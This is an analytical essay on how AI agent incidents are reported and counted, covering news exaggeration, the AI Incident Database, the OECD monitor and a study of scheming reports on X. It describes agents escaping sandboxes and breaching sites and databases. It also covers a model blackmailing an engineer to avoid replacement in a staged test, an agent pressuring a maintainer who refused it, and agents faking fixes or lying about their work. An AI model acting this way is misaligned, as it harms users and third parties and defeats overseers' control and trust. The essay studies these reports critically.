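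The patterns describe each subject's share of reports, which can fall while the number of reports on that subject rises. Suppose the monitor finds 1,000 reports in one year, 100 of them about privacy, and 2,000 the next year, 150 of them about privacy. Privacy's share has dropped from 10% to 7.5%, though the number of privacy reports rose by half. A burst pattern would also appear if journalists took up a subject after a scandal and then lost interest, whether or not the harm itself comes and goes.

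The same problem affects the total. The OECD says on the monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a talk about the monitor, the OECD's team described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. Both comparisons sensibly adjust for the large growth in news about AI, but not for how much people use it. If investors' excitement doubled the number of AI stories, the incident share would fall even if agents behaved no better.

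### How one number travelled

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The story is useful for studying exaggeration because many outlets repeated it within days.

Axios called these "security incidents" in its headline, but the article described them much more broadly, as cases in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The number came from unnamed sources, who told Mills that the incidents had happened in recent months, both in internal tests and in the real world. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. The total included both failed and successful attempts to get round safeguards, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The article contained nearly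 everything a careful reader needed, but someone who read only the headline would have imagined tens of thousands of break-ins.

The word "incident" was already being used loosely. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* covered a survey by the security firm Check Point. The 54% figure includes employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, which was the most common of the survey's three categories, at 41%, and can happen without an AI system doing anything wrong.

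Mills also wrote that the number indicated a problem "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. That doesn't follow, because if 20,000 runs go wrong when the agent cheats on the same impossible task, the company has only one problem to fix. Tom's Hardware repeated the phrase in its headline.

Less than an hour and a half after Axios published its report, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). The title describes an increase, but Axios had reported that more incidents existed than the public knew about, and had given no earlier total for comparison. "Toll" also suggests casualties. Marcus did repeat the caveat that most incidents had caused no known harm, and reasonably asked what had happened in the rest. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, went further and told its readers that "these security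 breaches have increased rapidly over the past few weeks", although the increase in those weeks was in the number of disclosures.

Other outlets described a different kind of event. The Italian trade site Cyber Security 360 wrote of "cyber incidents" and a "tsunami". Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) added to its headline that some of them involved government sites. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interfered with such sites, but Mills mentioned this as one of several recent disclosures comparable to the tens of thousands of incidents. Digital Trends reported that the sources were unnamed and that some cases came from routine red-teaming, but omitted that most had caused no known harm.

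Some of the mistakes made the incidents sound less serious. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that none of the incidents on the list could have had real-world consequences, but Axios had written that most were not known to have caused harm. Mother Jones described the behaviour as something the companies "facilitate for internal safety testing", which leaves out the cases outside the laboratory. Its headline also said the companies had announced the investigation, although Axios had attributed the number to unnamed sources.

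Some outlets retold the story without exaggerating it further. The Turkish broadcaster A News kept nearly all the caveats. The Russian article *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026) warned that tens of thousands of incidents did not mean tens of thousands of real attacks. It also cited Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, reporting that the sandbox escapes described there were of low severity and that the model had stopped and reported what it had done. Checking the system card takes a reporter perhaps an hour, and it gave readers context that was missing from Axios's headline.

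### What a small rate can explain

Mills' sources said the number was large because Anthropic and other developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces many incidents. The table shows how many incidents different rates would produce.

| Test runs | 1.5% of runs | 5% of runs | 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
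| 500,000 | 7,500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The left-hand column uses Opus 5.5's rate of attempted sandbox escapes. At that rate, a company needs about 670,000 runs to reach even 10,000 incidents, so "hundreds of thousands of runs" would barely be enough. But some tests provoke bad behaviour far more often. According to the Russian article, in another simulated test Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 what looked like login details for a public software registry, and the model took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs. In a third of the cases, it suspected that it was being tested. At a rate of one half, 40,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

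So ordinary testing alone could produce that many cases, but nobody has published how many came from tests, and Mills' sources were clear that some did not. A developer could settle most of the question by publishing separate totals for tests and everything else.

The definition of an incident affects the count at least as much as the rate does. When Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs for break-ins at real organisations, it found three incidents. If 1.5% of those runs had contained an attempted escape, and Anthropic had counted every attempt, it would have found about 2,100. A newspaper could have used either figure in a headline about "AI incidents" to describe the same agent behaviour.

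### A thought experiment and a staged test

In 2023 news outlets around the world reported an AI incident that had never taken place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone was ordered to destroy air defence missiles. In his account, the drone earned points for each target, but a human operator sometimes forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

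The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a summary of the talk. Within days, headlines announced that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a simulated test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run.

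The reporters' mistake is understandable, since they had a named officer with the right job title and a written summary from a respectable society. But they relied on one source when the Air Force's press office could have told them more. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and he may well be right, since a badly chosen reward can produce strange behaviour, but a list of incidents should include only things that have happened.

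Anthropic's blackmail scenario is a subtler case, because the model did what the headlines described. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The firm's emails, which the model could read, revealed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Even when the emails said the new system shared the model's values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

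TechCrunch reported in a headline that Anthropic's new model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. The article explained that the firm was fictional, but people who saw only the headline could easily think that Anthropic's staff had received threats. The affair the model threatened to reveal and the plan to switch it off were also invented. In June 2025 Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. Many of them also resorted to blackmail, but Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

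The test shows that Opus 4 could choose blackmail under pressure, which is worth knowing before anyone gives such a model access to a real company's emails. But the 84% blackmail rate comes from one scenario that Anthropic designed to produce the behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from assistants in ordinary offices. A story that described the setting in its first sentence would have been accurate and nearly as alarming.

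### Whether alarming stories are advertising

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies benefit from frightening coverage, because a model that can get around its safeguards seems very capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its technology but describes the effects as harmful instead of beneficial. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict doom and people who sell AI exaggerate its powers in much the same way.

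Some of the coverage reads like advertising. Mills, reporting the warnings of AI executives and safety researchers, wrote that the new models complete tasks with "extraordinary resilience". The same criticism has some force for staged tests and for company reports that nobody else can check, where the developer chooses the scenario and tells the story.

The argument that AI companies publicize incidents to advertise their products is much less convincing for the break-ins of 2026, because the affected parties confirmed them. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI had admitted any involvement. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and reached non-public files. OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal. Neither Hugging Face nor the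 Australian government had any obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's products, and a company that wanted the publicity would not have waited so long.

OpenAI has also paid a price. It paused training of its most capable models in September, which is an expensive way to impress investors.

A company may still gain from a true story, or describe a real break-in in flattering terms. An affected party can usually confirm what an agent did to its servers, but it can't know whether that took unusual skill. No affected party comparable to Hugging Face has confirmed Axios's figure of tens of thousands. Anyone who wanted stricter regulation, or wanted the models to look formidable, would have had reason to give a reporter a large number.

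## How incident databases turn reports into counts

Axios's figure of tens of thousands of incidents came without a list of cases, so outsiders cannot check it. An incident database lists its cases and links each entry to the news stories or documents behind it, which readers can open. But before anyone can count the entries, a person or a program has to decide which stories describe an incident, and which of those describe the same one. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on human editors for this, and the OECD's monitor relies on software.

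### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation's shared accident records. Commercial flying became much safer over several decades, and he attributed much of that progress to those records. Richards and colleagues point out that specialist teams investigate air accidents and write detailed records, whereas the AI Incident Database has no investigators and relies on what others have published.

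A report goes through four steps:

1. Someone submits a link to a news article, court document or company statement through a web form. Anyone can do this, and nobody has to.
2. An editor decides whether the event qualifies. The database accepts alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system, and a plausible argument that harm occurred is enough.
3. The editor either attaches the report to an existing incident or opens a new one. Only a new incident raises the total.
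4. Editors fill in the date, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed.

In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, built from 4,743 reports. By 17 June 2026 it held 1,505, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

The first step, submitting reports, depends on very few people. A handful of submitters have each sent in hundreds of reports, while most have sent one. The most prolific submitters are current or former editors. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Incidents have between 1 and 58 reports attached, but this number poorly reflects how much press coverage they received.

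Editors also make labelling mistakes. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 reports editors had tagged as official responses from a developer or deployer met the database's own definition. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other parties, or a company's answers to a journalist or regulator.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from a news feed, and language models make most of the decisions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

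1. Event Registry, a news monitoring platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. The OECD runs a summary of each event through a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to discard irrelevant ones. It then uses a larger model, GPT-4o, to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
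3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, produces a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm and the country. It works from three articles, which the OECD selects by the ranking of their outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

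The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards this produces, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Even 10 a day would be 3,650 a year, more than twice as many as the AI Incident Database had collected in total by June 2026. Volunteers could not keep up with that volume, but the OECD states that it does not independently verify the information in the articles.

Real incidents are rare in the feed, so even a good filter can let in many false ones. Suppose 10 of a day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards and the filter catches nine of them. If it also lets in 1% of the other 990, the day's entries will include nine real ones and about ten false. The second model and the vote among articles should reduce such errors, but the OECD's description gives no accuracy scores for the current system.

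A long-running story can be counted as more than one incident. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, although the fifth step should catch some of these duplicates. The breach of Hugging Face made news on 16 July, 21 July and 26 August 2026, so it could have produced three entries.

The models also write each summary when they create the entry, so the summary reflects the earliest reports. An entry created on 16 July would probably have attributed the breach to an unknown attacker, because that was what Hugging Face believed at the time.

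Comparisons with earlier years need particular care because the monitor changed its method in November 2024. Until then, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, it used an older classifier that looked for AI incidents in individual sentences, and a broader definition that included "deviations from expected performance". In tests on a few hundred selected sentences, about 89% of the sentences the classifier flagged described an incident, and it flagged about 90% of the sentences that did. It identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The OECD has been relabelling the old entries with the new method. In a chart that mixes old and new labels, a jump around November 2024 may come from the change of method.

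### When a summary becomes an incident

On 29 August 2026 the monitor added an entry called *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, had reported more than 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. That was nearly double June's figure. The monitor recorded news of all these cases as one AI incident. The model's explanation for the label was that the article "clearly describes multiple realized harms".

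This can make the count too low or too high. If the 300 cases were real and nobody else had covered them, the monitor has counted 300 incidents as one. If newspapers had already reported some of them, it has counted those twice. And if the observatory publishes a similar summary every month, it will add twelve incidents a year to the OECD's total, regardless of what agents do. A researcher who cites that total as evidence that incidents are rising will be relying partly on earlier claims that they are.

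The monitor has other entries like this one, and in a simple total they count the same as ordinary entries. In July 2026 it added *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, whose summary names no victim, company or date. In September it logged a warning about AI from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, as a hazard. In February it also logged *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* as a hazard, while noting that nobody had reported direct harm. By contrast, an ordinary entry from April 2026, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, names the company, the model and the coding tool, and reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

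The software's questionable entries stem partly from the OECD's definitions, which allow an incident to be a "series of events" and a hazard to be a "circumstance". A model that follows them literally can file a monthly summary as an incident and a warning as a hazard. Human editors also group cases together. For example, the AI Incident Database has a single entry for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Counting agent incidents from the OECD's entries still requires reading them first and removing those that describe other people's counts.

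### How counting rules change a total

The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, can produce very different counts. In one case an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts. Investigators found that no harm had resulted. The test therefore contains:

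- 19 incidents, if every unsanctioned action counts
- 10, if every run with such an action counts
- 1, if the whole test counts as a near harm
- 0, if an incident requires actual harm, as it does for the OECD

The definition of an incident matters most here. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", meaning significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. A database using that definition would probably include the test, because the definition doesn't require harm. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is broader still, accepting controversies as well as incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that it listed scientific journals publishing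 papers with AI-generated introductions, which does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

How a database counts hazards and tests can change how common harm appears to be. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the 487 records in Enkrypt AI's registry. A real party suffered harm in 184 of them, or 38%. But 285 of the records are research demonstrations or responsibly reported weaknesses, and only five of those involved real harm. If researchers published another 285 like them, the share of records involving real harm would fall to about a quarter, even if agents were doing as much damage as before.

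Duplicates inflate a count unless someone merges them. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Without the merging, their total would have been 24% higher. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports on the GTG-1002 hacking campaign under one incident number. The campaign would have counted as about 30 incidents if editors had counted each target separately, or 34 if they had counted each report.

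Long episodes are harder to divide into incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors describe the cases that gave them the most trouble. In the Dutch child benefits scandal, nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Editors could record one incident or one for each family. In disinformation campaigns, the editors open a separate incident for a single fake, such as a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, if journalists have written enough about it. Otherwise they record the campaign as a whole, so the number of incidents depends partly on how reporters divided up their stories.

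OpenAI's agents edited DseWiki in bursts between May and July, and researchers later found traces of agents on 12 more websites. A database editor could reasonably count this as one incident or 13.

Paeth and colleagues suggest treating repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harm. This would help when a coding agent deletes files for hundreds of users in the same way. The editor would still need to know that the cause was the same, which news reports often don't establish. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists, and Paeth and colleagues note that even compulsory reporting would not solve that problem, because a company can't report what its logs didn't capture. An editor also can't always tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

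The dates a database assigns to incidents can create a false trend. OpenAI published six reports on 16 September 2026, and four of them describe behaviour with a known date, in October 2025 and in April, May and July 2026. A database that dates incidents by publication would put all six in September, while one that dates them by event would spread those four over ten months. Event dates are better for studying how agents behave, but they make recent months appear to have fewer incidents until late disclosures arrive. Databases can't always choose which date to use. The AI Incident Database lists GTG-1002 under 13 November 2025, the month in which Anthropic published its report, although the attacks had happened earlier.

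### Which incidents get in

The public breakdowns by submitter, company and country predate most agent incidents. Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database as of 5 May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. The seven most frequent names in the submitter field accounted for just over 70% of them. One of the seven is "Anonymous", which may be many people, and another is AIAAIC. But four named individuals supplied about half of all incidents.

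Incidents were also concentrated among a few companies, though less so. Tesla was the deployer in 39 incidents, Facebook in 36 and Google in 28. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of incidents in the March 2025 data involved a large technology company as developer or deployer. They also found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. A small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on such government systems, so the cluster may reflect the editors' interests as much as ShotSpotter's failings.

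In 2024, AIAAIC had a field for the country of an incident, but the AI Incident Database did not. Of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, 424 (46.9%) were American, 59 British, 53 Chinese and 21 Indian. AI systems probably don't fail more often in Britain than in China, which has about twenty times as many people and a large AI industry. Language is a likelier explanation, at least in part. Richards and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media, and in 2024 its biggest source was the *Guardian*.

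Newer records devoted to agents have a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues examined 336 records in which a generative AI system had acted as an agent, and a single website was the first source for 75 of them. Real harm had occurred in 24% of the records. The share rises to 31% when that website's records are excluded, and to 40% when those from the ten largest sources are excluded.

A second database offers some protection against one team's habits, but only if it collects its own cases. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 16 in the AI Incident Database and 20 in AIAAIC. Only six appeared in both, so anyone using just one database would have missed most of the cases in the other. MIT's *Incident overview* uses a language model to reclassify the reports in the AI Incident Database, so if its charts show the same rise as the original, they don't independently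 confirm it.

### Why totals for agents range from 30 to 698

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include unauthorised deletions, cyber intrusions and financial transactions, and interference with shutdown controls. Manifold's Agent Incident Ledger lists 59 since July 2025, and *Scheming in the wild* found 698 in five months of posts on X. The monthly rates are roughly one every two months in the Vienna database, four a month in the ledger and 140 a month on X, so they can't all be the rate at which agents misbehave.

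| Record | Total | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | Since 2022 | Incidents involving autonomous agents |
| Agent Incident Ledger | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend |
| Orca AI Incident Archive | 354 | December 2024 to September 2026 | Security cases, research, policy news and vulnerabilities |
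| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | 2022 to September 2026 | Incidents, attacks, weaknesses and research demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | Databases as of June 2026 | Failures in dealings between people and agents, broadly defined |
| *Scheming in the wild* | 698 | Five months | Users' posts about AI systems that appeared to scheme |

Much of the difference comes from scope. Of the 354 records in the Orca archive, which a vendor opened to the public in September 2026, 85 are pieces of research and 70 are policy items, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). Only 127 involve confirmed harm, and only 25 are labelled as runaway agents. The Agent Incident Registry has 92 records of safety failures with no attacker involved, the category closest to an agent incident in the strict sense. If we compare only the runaway-agent records and these safety failures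 with the Vienna database and the ledger, the four totals are 25, 30, 59 and 92. The collections still cover different periods, but the largest total is now less than four times the smallest.

Wang and colleagues have a high total because they count systems that many people would not call agents. One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told a journalist that it loved them. The journalist could have ended the conversation by closing the window. Their search still missed some incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, give or take roughly 100, so the two databases probably contain more than 900 under the same definition.

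The figure from X is high mainly because a user only has to notice something odd and post about it, whereas the ledger includes only publicly reported harmful actions. Adding the totals together could count some incidents more than once, since a well-known case such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a founder's live database in July 2025 could easily be in several of the collections.

### What the databases are good for

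The people who run these databases mostly don't claim to measure how often AI fails. The OECD calls its entries a likely subset of all incidents and a useful starting point. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry can't supply failure rates, and point out that NASA says the same of the aviation reports it collects. Misuse usually comes later, when someone presents a database's yearly totals as a chart of AI risk.

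A database can still give a minimum number of incidents, as long as its editors have merged duplicates and left out demonstrations and warnings. The AI Incident Database comes closer to meeting these conditions than the OECD's monitor does, though both record allegations. The minimum for agents may be a tiny fraction of the true number, but a few dozen well-documented cases are enough to show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions outside a laboratory.

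The databases' breadth is a stronger point in their favour. They cover self-driving cars, deepfake scams and coding agents, which no single company's logs do, and an incomplete record can still contain most of the kinds of failure that matter. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 types, and all 23 of the missed incidents fitted one of those types. This is encouraging, but those 23 were also public, so the check could not have found a type of failure that stays inside companies.

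The best use of a database may be to find out what safety tests leave out, which requires real cases but not a representative sample. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent with hidden instructions. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases cover only three of the registry's 12 points of attack. They all involve an attacker, so none resemble the registry's 92 failures without one. Replit's agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still do the same.

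Richards and colleagues are more doubtful about technical lessons. They argue that media reports rarely contain enough detail for engineers to avoid repeating a mistake, and that the AI Incident Database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to harm. That seems right for flaws deep inside a model, but many agent incidents have a simpler lesson. Replit's agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Even without knowing the model version or system prompt, an engineer can learn from this that an agent with permission to delete a live database may do so after being told not to.

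## What user posts reveal about agent behaviour

The Replit agent's deletion of a live database became known through posts on X before newspapers reported it. Most people who catch an agent misbehaving never speak to a journalist, but some post screenshots. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collects these posts to find incidents that the news misses. Its project, the Loss of Control Observatory, published its first five months of results in March 2026 as *Scheming in the wild*.

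### Why the researchers turned to X

The researchers argued that databases built on news over-represent the dramatic stories that journalists prefer, and a coding agent that gets round a ban on deleting files seldom makes a dramatic story. They also objected that a report can take weeks or months to appear in such a database, while a government responding to an emergency may need it within hours.

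In laboratory experiments, researchers often build a scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and a model may act differently if it recognises the test. Users' posts about their own agents, however, mostly describe ordinary work.

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so it requires both misalignment and concealment. "Scheming-related" also covers behaviour with only one of these elements, if it could be a precursor to scheming or help researchers understand it. For example, if an agent deletes files against orders and admits it at once, the incident is scheming-related. It becomes scheming if the agent blames a disk failure to hide what it did. The study's total of 698 counts scheming-related incidents, and the study gives no separate count of those that meet the stricter definition.

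### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected by keyword | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts kept by a first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The researchers collected only posts that mentioned AI and contained a word or emoji suggesting scheming ("bypass", "lie") or alarm ("terrifying", a skull emoji). Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, because the researchers wanted transcripts rather than opinions. They consider shared links impossible to fake, but these only cover chatbot conversations. Evidence about agents usually comes as a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

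A cheap language model first screened the posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 3 means that an ordinary error is at least as likely an explanation as scheming. A 5 means that a transcript or screenshot makes the ordinary explanation less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A 7 should concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious scheming or related behaviour.

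Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score and one that itself indicates a reservation. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The total is sensitive to small changes in strictness. If a slightly stricter scorer had given a 4 to one in five of the incidents that scored 5, the total would have fallen by about 103.

The protection against fakes is mostly a set of instructions to the scoring model. It had to penalise jokes, advertising, role-play and behaviour that the user had deliberately provoked, choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and assume an ordinary error when in doubt. These rules should remove careless fakes, but a plausible forged screenshot could still pass. The researchers looked into the background of some cases, and suggest also contacting the people who posted when a use requires more safeguards. They compare their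 data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects of medicines, because regulators find those reports useful even though they can't vouch for each one.

### How well the scoring model did

Two human experts scored 52 posts, and the researchers tested nine language models against the experts' consensus. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

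A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus.

This doesn't quite mean the model was better than a human expert. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which evens out their quirks and is easier to match than either person's scores. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models and to report its score, so some of its lead may be luck.

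A bigger problem is that almost all the posts the model screened were irrelevant. It passed only 895 of 183,420. If it wrongly passed just one in 500 of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of those 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare. Having people check a random sample of the 895 would have been more informative.

### When several posts describe one incident

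Of the 895 posts, 112 were about the same incident. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, deleted or archived hundreds of emails from the inbox of a user, Summer Yue, and ignored her repeated commands to stop. If these posts had not been merged into one incident, they would have made up an eighth of the total.

Software merged posts with similar wording, and then posts that named the same product and type of action within 60 days. The final step was a manual review of larger groups, for which the researchers list Claude Opus 4.6 as a tool.

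The review made at least one mistake, counting five posts about Replit as five separate incidents. Two of the posts describe the same deleted database, two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be the well-known one from July 2025, three months before the study period began.

A few errors like this hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the study dates incidents by when people posted, which may be long after the agent acted. They also show that posts on X are not independent of the news. The study's examples include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business involving its coding agent Kiro, and a lawsuit reported by Reuters.

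### What the fivefold rise rules out

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or from about 2 a day to 10. Statistical tests show that chance variation between days is extremely unlikely to explain the rise. The researchers compared the rise with two other counts from X to check whether people were just talking more about AI going wrong.

| Count | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Change |
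|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts kept by the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

If people had only been complaining more, incidents should have risen by about 1.3 to 1.7 times. A regression on the daily counts showed growth of about 47% a month, which fell to roughly 27% after controlling for both kinds of post. General talk about AI therefore explains part of the rise but leaves much of it unexplained. A change of scorer can't explain the rest, since the same model scored all five months.

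Neither comparison measures how much people used agents. OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. A programmer who switched from a chatbot to an agent that winter may have complained about AI no more than before, but was now using a tool that could delete files on their computer.

Users may also have become more likely to post usable evidence. The share of screened posts that led to a qualifying incident rose from 0.21% to 0.61%. Agents may have behaved worse, or users may have learned from a widely shared case that a screenshot of the agent's commands gets more attention than a complaint. If agent use tripled and users became 60% more likely to post usable evidence, the count would rise 4.8-fold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Those two figures are invented, but nothing in the study rules them out.

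The researchers also list more capable models, wider use, changed reporting and changed behaviour as possible causes, and accept that their method can't reliably track whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The only incident to score 8 began in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent submitted an ordinary change to matplotlib, an open-source Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Some user posts also said that the agent resubmitted its code under another persona.

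The evidence for this case is much better than a screenshot. Shambaugh, the person affected, confirmed the story in his own account. Other people could see what the agent did on the software platform GitHub and on a blog. Its owner later shared its system prompt, and the researchers found that it did not explicitly ask for anything like the attack.

The events are therefore well established, but their cause is less certain. The owner supplied the system prompt and had an obvious interest in appearing not to have ordered the attack. A system prompt also contains only an agent's standing instructions, so it might not show everything the owner may have typed later. The researchers cautiously conclude that the agent chose this strategy itself. That seems more likely, but confirming it would require the full log.

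The case is also an odd top scorer for a study of scheming, because the agent acted mostly in the open, attacking Shambaugh by name in a public blog post. The researchers class this as "strategic misalignment", meaning several steps towards a goal that the user or developer did not intend. The case matters because the agent put pressure on a person who had the authority to refuse it.

### What users can see and who posts

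Users can only report deception they notice, so the collection of posts from X probably under-represents the most successful deception, the kind that people studying scheming worry about most. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told one user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. An agent running on the Kimi model pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus. In both cases the user eventually found out. The researchers found no clear cases of models misreporting their own reasoning, and suggest that users may be unable to spot them.

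Many of the posts rely on the agent's own confession. One coding agent faked data to make a bug look fixed and said it had done so "so you'd stop being angry". The fake data are good evidence of what the agent did, but its explanation is weaker evidence of why, because a language model asked for its motive will usually give a plausible one whether or not it is true. The researchers warn that chains of thought have the same problem, and they trust incidents more when the evidence is an action.

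Incompetence is another possible explanation, especially for the worst damage. A user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it wiped their entire D: drive, including years of photographs. Another agent, Claude Code, destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. The researchers accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain such cases better than a hidden goal. Both cases count as agent incidents, but they are weak evidence of scheming.

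The people who post are also an unusual group. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and the search terms are English, so the collection probably contains few incidents from hospitals, government offices or people who post in other languages. It also can't be used to rank AI companies by safety, because a company whose coding agent is popular with frequent posters will appear more often even if its agent is the safest available.

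Still, user posts cover a part of agent use that other sources mostly miss. System cards describe tests, and the traces on DseWiki came from a developer's own training runs, whereas these posts come from customers. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could get the place, apparently without the user's knowledge. No newspaper would have sent a reporter to find that, and few companies would have written an incident report about it.

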